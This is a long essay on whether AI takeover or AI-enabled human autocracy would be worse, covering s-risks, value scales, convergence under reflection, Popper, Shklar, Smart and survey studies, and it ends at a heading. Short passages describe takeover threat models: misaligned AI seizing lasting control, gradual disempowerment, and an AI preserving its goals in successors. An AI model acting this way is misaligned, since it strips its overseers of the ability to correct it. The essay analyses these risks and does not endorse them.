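# Do minds agree more about the worst outcomes than the best? What this means for comparing AI rule with human autocracy

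## Two ways to compare an AI ruler with a human one

Advanced artificial intelligence could put lasting control of the world into very few human hands, or none at all. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems that do not share their makers' intended goals gain that control. In a *human autocracy*, one person or a small group gains it, with AI doing the work that once required armies and civil services. Deciding how much effort to spend on preventing each requires some view about which is worse. A small literature on this question has begun to appear, mostly essays and forum debates from 2025 and 2026. Part of the debate depends on the claim that thoughtful agents would agree more firmly about what is terrible than about what is best.

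*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario in which human autocracy comes about through AI. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of losing to China, merges all American AI development under a classified council, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and one other firm draft most of the council's proposals and filter everyone else's news. The executives could seize power openly but have no need to. Such a regime would be hard to remove, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the economic and military work. Even a dictator's death might not end it, since a government run by AI could preserve the dictator's values indefinitely.

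An AI takeover might be sudden or gradual. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. The outcome could then persist because, as Anthony DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an AI with settled goals evaluates every plan by those goals, including any plan to change them, so it will tend to build successors with the same goals.

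An AI ruler could be worse than a human one in two ways. The *positive-value comparison* ranks rulers by the share of achievable good each would create. The *worst-outcome comparison* ranks them by how likely each is to cause extreme suffering on a vast scale, and how much of it. A ruler can do well on one and badly on the other. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction when it lists the harms of concentrated power. It separates tyranny, such as the Khmer Rouge's murder of a quarter of all Cambodians, from missing out on really good futures, which even a benevolent dictator could cause by imposing an unexamined worldview for ever. Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, touches on both harms.

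### A scale that runs below zero

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill score futures by how good they are. A best feasible future, meaning one as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. Extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0, and the simplest example is an empty universe. They call a future above 0.9 near-best and one above 0.5 mostly great.

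The numbers come from choices between gambles. A future is worth 0.2 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 20% chance of a best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction. If a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction is better than getting some other future for certain, that future is worth less than 0.5.

The same method gives negative values to futures worse than extinction. If a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future, and otherwise a terrible future B, is exactly as good as extinction, then p × 1 + (1 − p) × v(B) = 0, so v(B) = −p/(1 − p). Someone who would need at least a 50% chance of the best future to accept the gamble values B at −1, and someone who would need at least 99% values it at −99. Some moral views don't allow outcomes to be compared this way at all, as Forethought acknowledges, and for them the scale is at most a rough picture.

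A future that loses nearly all its possible value ends up close to zero, which is very different from falling below zero. Suppose value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Forethought counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. On that scale, it is almost indistinguishable from an empty universe, even though the galaxy would be full of flourishing lives. One of the scale's creators warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that talk of tiny fractions can mislead people into thinking such futures are barren.

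Much of the writing on how good the future could be focuses on outcomes of zero value or better. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats both extinction and misaligned AI takeover as roughly zero-value futures, and mostly leaves aside futures that are worse than nothing. That simplification suits his purpose of asking how to make good futures better, but it cannot settle the comparison of worst outcomes because it assigns every AI takeover about the same value.

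The scale may also extend much further below zero than above it. By definition, extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. Forethought doubts that there is any meaningful floor below zero, since one could always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it bigger or its suffering worse. A floor would also imply, oddly, that once a world had nearly reached it, any amount of further suffering would barely make it worse, and a small added good could justify that suffering.

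A made-up case shows how the two comparisons can favor different rulers. Ruler A is certain to produce a future worth 0.01. Ruler B has a 98% chance of producing one worth 0.3 and a 2% chance of producing one worth −20. B is much better on positive value, with an expected 0.294 against 0.01, but A is better on worst outcomes because it never produces the catastrophe. Adding everything up gives B an expected value of 0.294 − 0.4, or about −0.11, so A is better overall. B would be better overall if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1.4%. Either ruler could be the AI, and nobody can estimate such chances for real rulers that precisely.

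### Vast suffering and its three routes

An *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Definitions differ slightly in how much suffering they require. Max Daniel's Center on Long-Term Risk talk, *S-risks* (2017), defines it as severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering there has been on Earth. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, which excludes present-day animal farming.

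Extinction alone is not an s-risk. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists a misaligned AI that wipes out humanity as a non-suffering risk, along with one that keeps humans as pets without causing them immense suffering. An s-risk also doesn't have to make the future bad overall, because a universe could hold vast suffering and even more happiness. Many people nonetheless use the term for outcomes worse than extinction. In *‘S-risks’*, the charity 80,000 Hours guesses that these outcomes are much less likely than extinction, but says this is hard to know because so few people study them.

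Suffering on this scale could come about in three ways:

- *Deliberate suffering* is suffering that a ruler wants for itself, for example out of sadism or hatred.
- *By-product suffering* is a side effect of some other aim, as when a ruler runs enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict what its rivals will do and some of those minds can feel pain.
- *Threat suffering* is suffering that someone inflicts to carry out a threat after the other side has refused to give in.

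Baumann uses different categories. He groups threats with sadism and revenge, as harm that an agent intends. A separate category covers natural suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as that of wild animals on other planets. For comparing rulers, it helps to treat threats separately, because a sadist wants the suffering, while someone who carries out a threat may think it terrible and inflict it anyway.

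### What a ruler would want on reflection

A ruler's present opinions may be a poor guide to what it does over thousands or millions of years, because it could have superhuman advisers and almost unlimited time to think. Debates about future rulers therefore often concern *extrapolated values*, meaning what an agent would want if it knew more and reasoned better.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of a woman buying her husband a birthday present. She suspects that after countless years of honest ethical reflection she could no longer justify giving his interests special importance, and would want to spend the money some other way. That later wish is part of her extrapolated values, even though she does not feel it now. Suppose also that her brother thinks presents are a waste and would rather save the money. If he reflected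 for just as long and ended up wanting to spend it exactly as she would after reflecting, this would be *reflective convergence*, in which agents with different starting values arrive at the same values after learning more and thinking longer.

People in forum debates often use "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition) to mean one person's extrapolated values, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for a combination of many people's. The difference matters when discussing a dictator, because his wishes aren't balanced against anyone else's.

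Strong convergence would make the choice of ruler much less important. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of ending well, because the dictator would work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. Forethought is sceptical. Present agreement might just reflect that nobody has yet thought for very long, much as two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but could be anywhere after a hundred miles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

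It also matters which beings would converge. Forethought separates the idea that beings with very different starting points, including aliens and AIs, would reach the same ethical views from the narrower idea that only beings who start close together would, as humans might. If the narrower idea is true, we could learn something from convergence about a human autocrat, but very little about an AI whose values started far from ours.

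### Agreement, weight and motivation

The claim about terrible outcomes is easy to confuse with the *asymmetry of agreement*, which is the claim that reflection leads to more agreement about what is bad than about what is best. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, makes a similar claim when it calls avoiding astronomical suffering a common denominator of almost all plausible value systems. DiGiovanni writes that most moral views hold that severe suffering should be prevented but differ on what is positively valuable. The asymmetry could hold even if people disagreed a good deal about which things are bad, as long as they disagreed more about which are best.

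The *asymmetry of weight* is the claim that suffering counts for more than a comparable amount of happiness. How much more is a separate dispute. MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty between moral views, bads such as suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. Some negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, hold that no amount of good can make up for a net increase in its most intense forms. (Philosophers also use "the Asymmetry" for a view about creating new people, on which adding a miserable life is bad but adding a happy one is at best neutral. That is a different matter again.)

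Bad things can also get extra weight from how a view adds up goods and bads. Suppose that the value of good things levels off as they multiply, so that a happy civilisation around a single star already gets halfway to the maximum, and that the badness of suffering levels off in the same way. Forethought considers a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that gives one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to bad things. If goods and bads are totalled separately, those bad things subtract about half the maximum, and the future scores roughly 0.5 although nearly everyone in it flourishes. If the bads are subtracted from the goods before the levelling-off is applied, the same future scores almost 1.

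People can agree that suffering is bad without agreeing that it counts for more than happiness. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, and a negative utilitarian both think agony is bad, but they disagree about how much happiness could make up for it. In Carlsmith's example, if each had unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would pursue bliss and the negative utilitarian nothingness. Conversely, a person who counts suffering ten times as much as happiness can be right to do so even if nobody else ever agrees.

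The last claim, about *motivation*, is that people act on what they agree about. But Forethought points out that many people come to believe they are obliged to give to charity and still do not give. Philosophers dispute whether a sincere moral belief must bring at least some motivation to act on it. Even if it must, people can avoid learning what would oblige them to change. Forethought suspects that the most common attitudes today would be to dismiss reflecting on what is good as confused or senseless, to expect one's views to survive it largely unchanged, or to see one's idealised self as undesirably alien. People who strongly disliked what their idealised self suggested would probably not do it.

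These claims affect different parts of the comparison. If a ruler would come to see vast suffering as terrible, and would act on that, Ruler B's 2% chance of catastrophe shrinks. If suffering counts for more, the −20 becomes more negative. Somebody who accepts both claims could end up either more or less worried about Ruler B, depending on which effect is larger. If a ruler comes to see suffering as terrible but isn't motivated to prevent it, deliberate cruelty may become rarer while by-product suffering continues much as before, because a ruler can sincerely deplore the pain of its simulated minds and still want the predictions.

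## Popper's claim that evils are easier to agree on than ideals, and the survey evidence

The belief that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals is much older than the debate about AI rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper defended it in the 1940s, when he was trying to understand how well-meant politics could end in tyranny. The rise of fascism in his native Austria and the war that followed moved him to write his two main political works, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called his "war effort". The political theorist Judith Shklar later based a defence of liberal government on a similar belief. Some of their reasons apply much better than others to a ruler who could think for a million years.

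### Popper's two reformers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper attacked the view that politicians should first settle on an ideal state and then remake all of society to match it. His 1940 lecture *Ideal and reality in society*, which shares much of its wording with the book's ninth chapter, contrasts two kinds of reformer. The Utopian engineer works from a blueprint of the complete society, while the piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and fights them one institution at a time, for example with health insurance or arbitration courts. Popper thought the piecemeal engineer would win far more support.

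Popper argued that people who are suffering can judge for themselves that their condition is bad, and others can hardly claim they would like to change places with them. Social life is so complicated that almost nobody could tell from a blueprint for an ideal society whether it would work, whether it would make life better, or what suffering it would cause along the way. A plan for a single institution is simpler and does less damage if it goes wrong, so people have less to fight about. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, he added that people live through poverty, war and disease every day, and those who escape them meet others who can describe them. We know ideal goods only from our dreams and from poets and prophets, so people can proclaim them but can't really discuss them.

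Some of these claims about agreement concern values, and others concern predictions. Two people who want the same kind of society may still disagree about a blueprint for it because neither can foresee its effects. A ruler with superhuman advisers could foresee much more. Better forecasts would remove that source of disagreement about ideals, which might narrow the gap between agreement on evils and agreement on ideals. Any remaining gap would come from differences in what people value, and we can't infer the size of those differences from Popper's remarks about the complexity of social life.

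Popper was also writing about evils that already exist. Nobody has lived through the kind of suffering that matters most when comparing the worst outcomes. Many people know severe pain, but a trillion simulated minds in agony are as far from daily experience as any utopia. People who disagree about whether such minds can feel anything can't settle it by listening to their neighbours, which was Popper's method for poverty and disease.

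In a note to the same chapter, Popper made a separate claim about how suffering weighs against happiness. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a web page that reproduces part of the note, quotes him as seeing "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He wrote that people who suffer have a direct moral claim on our help, whereas a man who is doing well anyway has no such claim on us to make him happier. In a passage that the Center for Reducing Suffering also quotes, he added that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, and especially that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another man's pain. He called the matter "not one for rational argument", though another version of the note, on the quotation site Quotewise, has the milder "not completely decidable by rational argument". Either way, Popper expected discussion to bring people together on which evils are worst, but was much less confident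 that it could settle how much suffering counts.

Popper was hopeful that citizens of a democracy who agree on an evil and on a modest remedy can reach a compromise and act on it without violence. But he said in Brussels that some people love and venerate violence, and would find a life without it shallow. Argument can't convince such people unless they are willing to listen, and they may answer with a bullet. Popper also recalled the religious wars, in which people burned others alive with the kind intention of saving souls from eternal fire. The persecutors and their victims may well have agreed that hell was the worst thing that could happen to anyone. But they disagreed about how to avoid it, so their agreement didn't prevent the cruelty and even helped to justify it.

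Popper thought that disagreement about ideals can itself cause suffering. Rival Utopians cannot settle their differences by argument, so each must win the others over or crush them, and then suppress criticism for as long as the building takes. His main example was Plato, whose philosopher-rulers would start society afresh by sending everyone over the age of ten out of the city and raising the children themselves. Popper believed that such projects also defeat themselves, because they outlast their founders and the successors come to want something else. An AI government could keep the founder's aims fixed, so a ruler pursuing the best possible future might cause suffering for much longer than any Utopian Popper had to fear.

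### Shklar's greatest evil

Shklar's 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear" starts from a *summum malum*, or greatest evil, whereas political philosophers had often started from a *summum bonum*, a greatest good at which society should aim. The evil is cruelty, along with the fear it inspires and the fear of fear itself. Kaufmann's *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* quotes her description of it as something "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". A profile of Shklar on Bunk, a website about American history, calls this a wager that people might know together what they want to avoid without having to agree on how to live.

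The wager is a claim about agreement. Treating cruelty as the greatest evil is a claim about weight, but it differs from Popper's because it ranks one evil above others rather than weighing suffering against happiness. The phrase "would avoid if only we could" describes a motive, which Shklar relied on more than Popper did. In *On Negative Politics*, Walzer takes putting cruelty first to mean starting with what we most want to escape, and he connects it to the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century and to Shklar's escape from the Gestapo.

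But a person can dread cruelty to himself and be willing to inflict it on others. Fear supports liberal government because almost everyone is a possible victim and so has a reason to want limits on the state. A ruler whom nobody can remove lacks that reason, as does an AI that has secured lasting control. Shklar's argument explains why the ruled would agree to restrain their rulers, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what an unrestrained ruler would come to want.

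Cruelty, which she considers the greatest evil, is also narrower than suffering. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* quotes her definition of it as the deliberate infliction of physical pain, and secondarily of emotional pain. This definition covers deliberate suffering and would also cover threat suffering, because someone who carries out a threat means to hurt the victim, but it excludes by-product suffering, however many minds suffer. If people agree about cruelty in particular, their agreement may do little to prevent suffering that nobody intends.

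### Does pain show that it is bad?

Popper's remark that sufferers can judge for themselves resembles a common argument for suffering-focused ethics. In an introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding describe them as giving top priority to reducing suffering, and usually severe suffering in particular. The argument is roughly that a person in extreme pain doesn't need a theory to find it bad, because the badness is part of how the pain feels, whatever the person's religion, upbringing or politics. On this view, everyone who has felt such pain has direct evidence that at least one thing is bad.

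Pleasure may offer evidence of the same kind, since someone in bliss doesn't need a theory to find it good. If feelings can reveal value, it isn't obvious why they should reveal only the negative kind, and without some difference between the two, the argument doesn't support the asymmetry of agreement. A defender could answer that pain is more insistent. Someone in agony urgently wants it to stop, while a contented person who is missing out on bliss may feel no lack. This is close to Popper's remark about the man who is doing well anyway. It is a reason to think that suffering is more urgent, but people could accept it and still disagree about how many happy lives would justify one miserable one.

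A person who finds his own pain terrible may still not care about other people's. A torturer usually understands that his victim's pain is terrible for the victim, and inflicts it for that reason. One reply, which many people find convincing, is that agony is bad because of how it feels, and it feels the same whoever has it, so a person who thinks clearly about his own pain has no good reason to treat other people's differently. But an egoist can reject this conclusion without being mistaken about how pain feels. So can someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and who may support even eternal punishment precisely because it hurts.

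An AI may feel no pain. It could still know what causes pain, what people do to escape it and how nearly all of them describe it, but it would lack the experience that serves as evidence in the argument. Most humans have never been tortured, but they can extrapolate from burns and toothache, which an AI without feelings could not do. If it came to see suffering as terrible, it would be for some other reason, perhaps because its training had left it with human moral concerns. An AI that did feel pain would be in much the same position as the egoist, with direct evidence about its own pain but still needing some reason to care about ours.

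The argument from experience therefore gives more reason to expect agreement among humans than between humans and AIs. Even among humans, it most directly supports the claim that people will want to avoid their own agony.

### Smart's world-exploder

The best-known objection in English to strict negative utilitarianism, which tells us only to minimise suffering, comes from R. N. (Ninian) Smart. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), he imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering, however slight, that everyone now alive will face before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would surely regard this as wicked. He added that the view would even favour some painful murders, because the toothache and illness in store for a man usually outweigh the brief misery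 of being stabbed in the back. Knutsson notes that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had published a similar argument in 1955 against his own theory, on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils.

In the same paper Smart concedes to Popper that people agree more readily on evils than on goods, and that this gives a negative principle some advantages in politics. But he denies that this makes the principle true. Someone can accept everything Popper said about existing evils, and want governments to concentrate on them, and still think the happiness in ordinary lives is worth the suffering that comes with it.

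Smart's ruler would do extremely well in a comparison of worst outcomes, because after the explosion no human would be left to suffer and no future dictator could create an s-risk with human victims. The same ruler would achieve nothing in a comparison of positive value, since everyone would be dead.

Smart considered a reply that Popper could make. Alongside reducing suffering, Popper proposed two other principles, in short "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", and exploding the world seems to violate both. Smart answered that these principles rest on further reasons. We oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, but no misery could follow the explosion. He also argued that anyone who takes the duty to minimise suffering seriously should let it override the other two principles.

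His brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, answered the objection in *Negative utilitarianism*, writing that charity should prevent us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in Ninian's sense. Popper's own words support this. In *Utopia and Violence* he calls misery the most urgent problem of public policy and leaves happiness to private endeavour. That is advice to governments, and it doesn't imply that happiness has no value.

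Defenders of negative utilitarianism can also reply that a similar objection applies to views that count happiness and suffering equally. If only the total matters, a ruler with such a view should painlessly kill everyone if he can put much happier beings in their place. This suggests that part of the trouble comes from letting a total decide everything, however happiness and suffering are weighted, though Smart's ruler remains just as frightening. Another reply is to give suffering more weight than happiness without ignoring happiness. Whether a ruler should keep the world then depends on the weight he gives suffering and how much of each the world holds. If it holds 20 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, he will keep it if he gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, but not if he gives it thirty times the weight.

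Careful argument can also lead towards a view like the one Smart thought absurd. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) derives, from principles that many people find plausible, the conclusion that no amount of well-being can compensate for some depth of suffering. One of its two main premises denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which is roughly that enough lives only slightly worse than nothing would be worse than a large population in terrible misery. A reader who finds Mogensen's conclusion incredible can take that as a reason to reject a premise, so two people could agree that each step is valid and still come away with opposite views about how much suffering counts.

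### What people ask for in exchange

Psychologists have only recently studied how ordinary people make this trade-off. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans recruited online imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly feel something like falling in love while the rest constantly feel something like being tortured. Participants gave the percentage of happy people that would make it better for the world to exist than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for every tortured one. Other participants imagined that everyone in the world spends part of life in each state, and their average was 75%.

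Caviola and colleagues point out that participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love. If so, the three-to-one ratio could come from the examples, even if participants gave equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

A second experiment, with 356 Americans, tried to deal with this by describing a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), where −1 or +1 stood for a very mild feeling. Each participant saw one of four worlds. The last column below gives the break-even share for someone who follows the scale exactly, counts happiness and suffering equally, and takes "mild" to mean one point.

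| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Average share of happy people required | Break-even share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

When happiness and suffering were equally strong, people still wanted well over half the population to be happy, which fits the idea that people give suffering more weight than happiness. The gap looked larger for extreme feelings than for mild ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

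The answers for the two worlds where happiness and suffering differed in intensity are harder to explain. To make up for people in the worst suffering imaginable, participants asked for 82% of the population to be mildly happy, though weighting happiness and suffering equally would require 99%. Taken literally, that answer gives suffering less weight than happiness. To make up for people who were only slightly unhappy, they asked for 62% to be in bliss, when 1% would have been enough. No single weighting of suffering against happiness fits all four averages. Perhaps participants cared whether most people were happy, and adjusted only partly for how strongly anyone felt.

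Some earlier results were more extreme. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and give similarly intense pleasure either to one other person for ten minutes or to ten people for a minute each. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how much pleasure would change their minds, the lowest answer in minutes was 800, and all but one of those asked for a number of beneficiaries said that no number would be enough. But many people think it wrong to hurt one person for another's enjoyment, as pressing the button would, even if the result would be better overall. Caviola and colleagues asked only which worlds are better, and got much lower ratios. In an experiment on sharing money, Ben Tappin and Valerio Capraro found that people's preference for doing good was as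 strong as their preference for avoiding bad.

Giving suffering even modestly more weight than happiness can have large consequences. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the asymmetry in these studies, though weak, still supports a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world. Someone who trusted that total and cared about nothing else would have to take Smart's ruler seriously. Most of the survey's respondents would presumably be horrified, which is a reason to doubt that their answers express a settled view about the value of the world.

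### Agreement about bad lives and good ones

The spread of answers is a better measure of how far people agree about the weight of suffering than the average exchange rate. In the first experiment by Caviola and colleagues, the standard deviation was about 17 percentage points. A person one standard deviation below the average would accept a world with 59% happy people, or about 1.4 for each tortured one. A person one standard deviation above it would want 93%, or more than 12 for each. People who all consider torture terrible can therefore differ by a factor of nearly nine in how much happiness they require to make up for it.

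A 2017 study by the economist Dean Spears, summarised by Caviola and colleagues, is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people agree more about bad outcomes than good ones. Participants ranked populations of either 10 billion people or "many more", with lives that were bad, good or excellent. When the lives were bad, 69% thought the smaller population was better. When the lives were good, only 35% thought the larger one was better, and 46% did when they were excellent. So a clear majority agreed that more bad lives make things worse, but people were divided over whether more good lives make things better.

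Popper would have expected this pattern, but concern about overpopulation, which some participants mentioned in their comments, could also explain it. Anyone worried about crowding would prefer the smaller population every time, which would raise the 69% and lower the other two figures. Spears also never defined "many more". In a later study, he asked about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one both mattered morally to the decision. Only 15% thought that the misery alone mattered.

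Research on similarity may pose a problem for Popper's claim. In *Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad*, Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) argue that good things resemble one another more than bad things do, because many good qualities lie in a middle range with bad ones on both sides. A room can be too hot or too cold, and a person can be too timid or too reckless. If there are more ways for things to go wrong than to go right, people might find it easier to describe a good life than to list everything that would ruin one.

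However, people can agree that outcomes are terrible even when those outcomes have little in common, as with starvation and torture. The middle-range pattern also fits an adequate life better than the best possible one. People can easily agree on a comfortable room temperature, but that doesn't help them choose between filling the galaxies with contemplation and filling them with ecstasy. The finding does weaken one quick argument for the asymmetry, that all evils are basically the same. It also leaves room for dispute about which of several dreadful outcomes is the worst.

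In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of about 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had also moved further apart. Values connected with tolerance and self-expression diverged most sharply, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries grew more alike. This counts against some scholars' expectation that modernisation would bring everyone towards the same values. It matters less for whether people agree more about evils than about ideals, because questions about tolerance and obedience are not questions about agony. Popper and Shklar would have predicted a growing dispute over how to live. Supporting the other half of their claim would take evidence that views about torture and extreme misery had stayed close together, which these surveys weren't designed to provide.

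### Why present answers are a weak guide to reflection

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence that reflection would change people's answers. Caviola and colleagues found that participants cared about average happiness as well as the total, so they judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world as long as the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else and so raised the average. Most philosophers regard that as a serious mistake, since the new people's misery helps nobody. When prompted to reflect, participants more strongly preferred the population with the better total.

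The change gives some reason to hope that reflection will bring people together on suffering. It also shows that people's initial judgements were unreliable in a case where nearly everyone might have expected agreement. The reflection was a short survey exercise, far less than a ruler with superhuman advisers could do. Forethought's warning that people may agree now only because nobody has thought for very long also applies to agreement about evils.

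The results also depend on how researchers put the question. The experiments on existing populations gave a ratio of about three to one, but people regarded adding a happy person as good, and as good as adding an equally unhappy person is bad, which is a ratio of one to one. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, written for a group that commissions public reviews of research, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in this second finding. He expects answers to depend on which other populations are on offer, and thinks people might favour an asymmetry more strongly in some contexts, especially after reflection. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, thought the average person's views looked inconsistent, and so hesitated to let them guide moral philosophy.

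People's concern also often fails to grow with the number of victims, which psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. In a well-known experiment that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This matters a great deal for s-risks, because a ruler could sincerely think that suffering is terrible and react almost the same way to a thousand victims as to a trillion. Reflection might correct this, but we can't tell how much from a survey about 1,000 imaginary people.

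Human agreement might also come from a shared bias. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* discusses the worry that evolution has biased our intuitions towards the negative. An animal usually loses more offspring through a deadly injury than it gains through a single success such as mating, so natural selection would favour creatures that care more about losses. If so, humans might converge on giving extra weight to suffering because of their common ancestry, and an AI with a different history would have no reason to do the same. The human judgement could still be true, because evolution may have made our worst pains really more intense than our best pleasures. In that case, people who judge torture to be worse than love is good would be right about human lives.

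People can answer a survey without giving up anything, but acting on their answer might require a large sacrifice. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, observes that people judge failing to prevent extreme suffering very differently from causing it, even in a hypothetical case where donating a hundred dollars would prevent a great deal. He thinks the difference is far too large if the aim is to bring about the best outcomes. By-product suffering often involves a failure to prevent harm. A ruler may never decide to hurt anyone, but may decline to spend resources on a less painful way of getting something else.

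Surveys of the public are weak evidence about the person or small group who would gain lasting control. Taking over a country, let alone the world, may favour people who are unusually ready to use violence, including the kind of man who Popper thought would answer an argument with a bullet. For AI rulers, researchers have no comparable population to sample. They can question today's systems, but a future AI that had departed from its makers' intentions might have quite different values from those that today's systems express.

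## Two hedonists who disagree about the best experience

People can share an entire moral theory and still want very different futures. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. As hedonists, they think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and that the best future has the most happiness and the least suffering. But they still have to decide which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of energy and matter.

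Suppose one of the hedonists thinks the best experience is a calm bliss that a tiny digital mind can feel. She would run vast numbers of these minds for a few seconds each. The other prefers a rapture like the one people feel at great music, and thinks only a large, complicated mind can have it. Each believes the other's favourite produces a fiftieth as much wellbeing for the same energy. On Forethought's scale, each would give the other's ideal future about 0.02. If either ruled the cosmos, the other would think it had lost 98% of its possible value.

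Yet nobody suffers in either future. Each hedonist thinks the other's ideal has almost none of the value of their own, but would still prefer it to an empty universe, and an empty universe to one full of tortured minds.

### Free parameters and a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices *free parameters*, a scientific term for numbers that a theory leaves unfixed. People who aren't hedonists have even more. They need a theory of what makes a life go well, a view on whether anything else matters (wild nature, perhaps), exchange rates between different goods, and a formula for how quickly the value of each good levels off. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against a simpler theory, and how far one is willing to move from one's present values.

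An exchange rate alone can make an enormous difference. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Winter Cross imagines an AI that manages a restaurant's budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. If the AI gives meals more weight than the owners do, it may serve as many as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it always prefers happier customers, other things equal.

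Shared human tastes may not narrow the choice of experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a puzzle and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality common to them all. They also consider the reply that every mind is drawn towards some states and driven away from others, which could give even very different minds something to agree on. They answer that people often value experiences they find aversive, such as hard exercise and sad films.

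Those counterexamples are fairly mild. A runner may value the ache of a marathon, but very few people value hours of agony for their own sake. The reply may therefore work better for extreme suffering than for bliss, though it has limits there too. Researchers have made mice strongly desire a painful stimulus, which suggests that what a mind seeks isn't always a good guide to what hurts it.

Small differences in values matter so much because, on most of the moral views that Forethought considers, few futures come close to the best. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which might be things like happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that is perfect in four respects but scores 0.01 in the fifth is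 worth 0.01. The average future scores about 0.03, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

In this model, however, no future can be worse than extinction, because none of the factors can be negative. The model shows how one mistake could make a future nearly worthless, but gives no estimate of how often a mistake would make a future terrible.

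Some uses of resources may also be far better than all the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey that Forethought describes, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The best use of resources might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief, blissful experience running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A ruler who chose something slightly different and filled the galaxies with it could miss most of the value.

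The worst experiences also seem to be far worse than ordinary bad ones. A sadist looking for the worst use of the cosmos would therefore face much the same problem as a hedonist looking for the best. But everyone else can avoid terrible uses without knowing which is worst.

### Reflection as a random walk

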